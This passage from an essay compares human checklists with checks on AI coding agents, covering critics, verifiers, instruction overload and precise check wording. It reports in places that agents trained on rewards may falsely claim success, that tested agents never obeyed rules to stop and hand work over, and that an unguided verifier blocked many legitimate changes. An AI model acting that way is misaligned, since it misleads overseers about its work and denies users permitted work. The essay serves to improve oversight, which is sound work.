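| Critic's approach | What it saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
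|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task-first | Changes and full record | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and full record | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Neither approach is clearly better. Task-first critics seem to have a small advantage on Terminal-Bench, but of the two designs that saw only the changes, the claim-guided one started from a higher baseline (56.8% against 55.1%) and finished slightly ahead (62.7% against 62.0%). On SWE-bench, task-first critics did better than claim-guided ones without the full record and worse with it. Each design covers roughly 600 attempts, so one percentage point is only about six attempts.

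The comparison also differs from the one between independent and primed checks in hospitals, because telling a critic to disprove a claim directs it to look for errors. To test priming directly, researchers would have to tell some critics that the agent's answer is probably correct.

Withholding the full record from the critic is still a sensible default. Reading it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. On the visual tasks, critics that read the full record were also less helpful, with a preference of 13.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for critics that saw only the changes.

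### Do models miss the same things?

Adding critics helped less than it would have if each had noticed different faults. On Terminal-Bench, one critic raised the success rate from 56.8% to 62.7%, eliminating about 14% of the failures. If four critics had each independently eliminated 14% of the failures, the rate would have reached about 76%, but it reached only 65.8%. Some of the shortfall must come from faults that the agent couldn't repair even when a critic pointed them out. The four critics were also copies of one model, so they probably missed many of the same faults.

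Using different models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that better models will not automatically be more independent checkers.

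A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

People make the same mistakes as each other too. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The researchers ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of using the circle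 that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

Ron and colleagues nonetheless found that voting helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that took the majority answer failed on 131. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. A majority vote can override one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group has made.

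Models may share more errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But those models are no longer the latest, and forecasting is very different from reviewing code.

A critic that runs the work has an advantage over one that answers from memory, because the output can contradict what both the agent and the critic expected. The critic loses this advantage if it bases the expected output on the agent's misunderstanding. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that shared a developer with the critic did not consistently gain less from it. The two Qwen agents gained more than average from the Qwen critic on Terminal-Bench and mostly less than average on SWE-bench.

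### Fewer items, more precisely worded

Models, like surgical teams, rarely complete a long checklist in full. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, such as including one word and avoiding another. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of its essays when there were 10 rules, 23.8% when there were 40, and none when there were 80. At 80 rules, none of the other models obeyed every rule in more than 2% of its essays.

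Part of this is the same arithmetic that lowers surgical teams' scores, since a model with a 96.5% chance of obeying each rule would obey all 40 about 24% of the time. But models can also get worse at following each instruction as the list grows. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its lines of code within a set length 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5, the figure fell from 97% to 2%.

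Newer models still have this problem. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found that three models followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time. Given 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the researchers combined instructions at random and a few contradicted each other. For example, an answer can't meet both a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum. Real checklists can contain conflicts too, especially when several people have added items over the years.

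A long instruction file is not necessarily harmful, however. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with an instruction file of 25 to 500 lines. The file always contained one easy rule, to begin every function with a particular comment. The length of the file made no detectable difference to how often the agent followed the rule. The odds that it followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session, though not steadily. The number of demands an agent must meet at once may therefore matter more than the amount of text it must read. All these studies tested rules about the form of an answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about checks.

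The wording of an item also matters. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a conversational agent kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit but did not obey instructions about its manner, such as not being too agreeable. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 changes that agents had made to real software projects, and found that agents tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. A team could therefore test each item on a few jobs and reword or remove any that the agent ignores.

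### Checking item by item

The surgical coordinator asks for one answer at a time and is allowed to stop the team from continuing. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) gave a similar role to a second copy of the agent's model, called the verifier. The agents handled requests for a simulated airline. Before an agent changed a booking, the verifier read the conversation and either allowed the change or blocked it and named the missing step. One version of the verifier had only the text of the airline's policy. The other also had a checklist for each type of change, with items such as whether the customer had confirmed the booking after seeing a full summary.

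The table shows the share of 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No verifier | Verifier with policy | Verifier with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% | 60% |

The checklist helped all three agents, but its advantage over the policy alone was two to five tasks out of 50, which could be due to chance. On two larger sets of tasks, for a shop and a telephone company, the verifier with a checklist beat the one without by about five or six points, but was only about one point better than no verifier at all.

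Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 the same policy and checklist and asked it to review its own changes. Its score rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the separate verifier. The verifier was also GPT-5.4, so the additional gain came from separating the two roles, not from a different model's knowledge. A verifier may be more likely to reject a change that it did not just decide to make.

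Without the policy behind the checklist, the verifier blocked 60% of attempted changes instead of 44%, and agents completed fewer legitimate requests, because the verifier could no longer identify items that didn't apply. Surgical teams also have to judge when an item doesn't apply, such as introductions when everyone has worked together for years.

Some items don't need a model's judgement. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns a project's written rules into programs that check the agent's work, much as sensors check switches on a Boeing 777. Agents followed the rules 88.3% of the time with these checks and 67.0% with only the written rules. A plausible answer is also less likely to pass a program's check than a model's. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment with ten instructions at a time in which a model acting as judge passed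 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%.

### Rewarding the report of a failed check

American pilots can usually report an unintentional lapse without penalty. An agent has no licence to lose, but its training can reward it for hiding a failed check.

Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a claim of success, 0.3 for an honest report that a check failed, and 0 for a false claim of success that the grader catches. When the work has failed, training will favour the false claim unless the grader catches more than 70% of such claims. If a caught false claim loses 2 points, the grader needs to catch only about 24%. Real success must still score higher than an honest report of failure, or the model will learn to give up too easily.

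There is little direct evidence apart from OpenAI's report that rewarding admissions of failure reduced false claims. Zhang and colleagues told agents in several of their designs to write "unverified" if they could not run a check. The researchers measured how many tasks the agents solved, not whether the agents used the word when they should have.

The harness must also accept such an answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this on only ten questions, using a small model that had to search for facts in several steps. Without outside checks, the model answered none of the questions and kept going until it reached a limit. With checks that could reject an answer and end the run, it answered eight and declined the other two. This is evidence that an agent can stop for a stated reason, but not that it will report a failed check honestly when nobody else has seen the result.

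Agents also seem to struggle with rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules for work done by AI. None ever obeyed a rule to hand the work over, even after a reminder. The samples were small, but a developer who writes "stop and report if the check fails" should test whether the agent does stop.

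### What agents lack

Several things that keep people careful have no clear counterpart in an agent. A nurse may feel that the patient is hers to protect. A pilot may take pride in flying properly when nobody is watching. People also fear blame and care what their colleagues think of them. Concern for colleagues' opinions helped spread good practice among the Michigan intensive-care units. An agent usually keeps no memory of a job after finishing it and doesn't have to face the same colleagues next week. Developers can retrain a model that cuts corners, but this affects later versions and is a poor equivalent of personal responsibility.

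Models learn from text written by people who do have these motives, and they may imitate some of the resulting behaviour. None of these experiments measured whether this imitation makes them check more carefully. Teams therefore can't rely on an agent's sense of duty to make up for a vague checklist item or a missing check, the way hospitals often do with nurses, and someone on the team still has to answer for the result.

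Not having these motives also removes some obstacles. An AI critic isn't worried about offending a senior surgeon or losing a promotion, so whether it speaks up depends mostly on its instructions. Zhang and colleagues have not shown whether an agent that expects a critic takes less care, as less experienced nurses apparently did when they knew a colleague would check after them.

| What helped people | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Evidence with agents |
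|---|---|---|
| Leaders explain why and show how | Initial instruction | Small, uneven gains. No separate test of giving reasons |
| Local adaptation and coaching | Checklist for each action, with feedback on what is missing | Promising, but the checklist's own effect is uncertain |
| Team training, so that juniors speak up | Separate critic whose objections go to the agent | The strongest: all four designs raised the average on both coding benchmarks |
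| A moment that suits the work | Reminders after edits, and gates before time runs out | Reminders had mixed results. Two gates did better when they came earlier |
| Someone who can stop the work | Verifier that blocks an action | Better results for three airline agents, little change elsewhere |
| Sensors that read the switch | Programs that test the rules | Higher compliance in one comparison |
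| Reporting without punishment | Training that rewards honest reports of failure | Thin: one developer's account |
| Routine line audits | Review of transcripts | Good at finding failures. No test here of whether it prevents them |
| Ownership, pride, fear of blame, standing among colleagues | None that is clear | None |

### Rewriting "output verified"

Suppose an online shop exports its orders to a spreadsheet every month, and the March file is missing the orders from 31 March. An agent fixes the export, and its checklist includes the item "output verified". The agent could tick this after running the export, glancing at the first few rows, or rereading its own code. It is unclear from the wording which of these is required, and the item could be improved in at least three ways.

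**Version 1.** "After your last edit, run the March export. Report whether it finished without an error and how many orders the file contains."

This requires a specific action at a specific time, and a program could confirm that the agent took it. The action would reveal a crash or an empty file, including one caused by a late edit. But the agent has nothing to compare the number of orders with, so a file still missing the orders for 31 March could pass.

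**Version 2.** "After your last edit, run the March export. Count the orders from 1 to 31 March directly in the database and add up their value. Report both sets of figures, and do not mark this item as done if they differ."

This should reveal the missing orders. But the agent writes both the export and the database query, so it may make the same mistake in both. If both wrongly treat midnight at the start of 1 April as part of March, the figures will agree.

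**Version 3.** "A separate checker receives the original request and the repaired program, but not the agent's report. It exports a test database prepared by the accounts team, which contains one order from 23:59 on 31 March, one from 00:00 on 1 April, and a product with the code 00417. The checker opens the exported file in the spreadsheet program and confirms that it shows the first order, leaves out the second and keeps the zeros in the code. It then repeats the test with the old export program and confirms that the test fails, as it should. If it cannot complete a step, it writes 'unverified' with the reason, and the repair goes to a person."

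The expected answers now come from people who know what the export is for. Running the old program shows that the test can detect the original fault. Opening the file matters because spreadsheet programs often turn 00417 into 417, even when the file itself is correct.

| Fault | "Output verified" | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export crashes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
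| Orders from 31 March are still missing | Perhaps | No | Yes, if the query is right | Yes |
| An order from 1 April is included | Perhaps | No | Only if the query does not repeat the mistake | Yes |
| Product codes lose their zeros on opening | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
| The export leaves out 29 February in leap years | Perhaps | No | No | No |

Version 3 takes the most work, because somebody has to prepare the test data and a second model has to run the check. But the shop can reuse the data every time an agent changes the export, and can add an order from 29 February to it.
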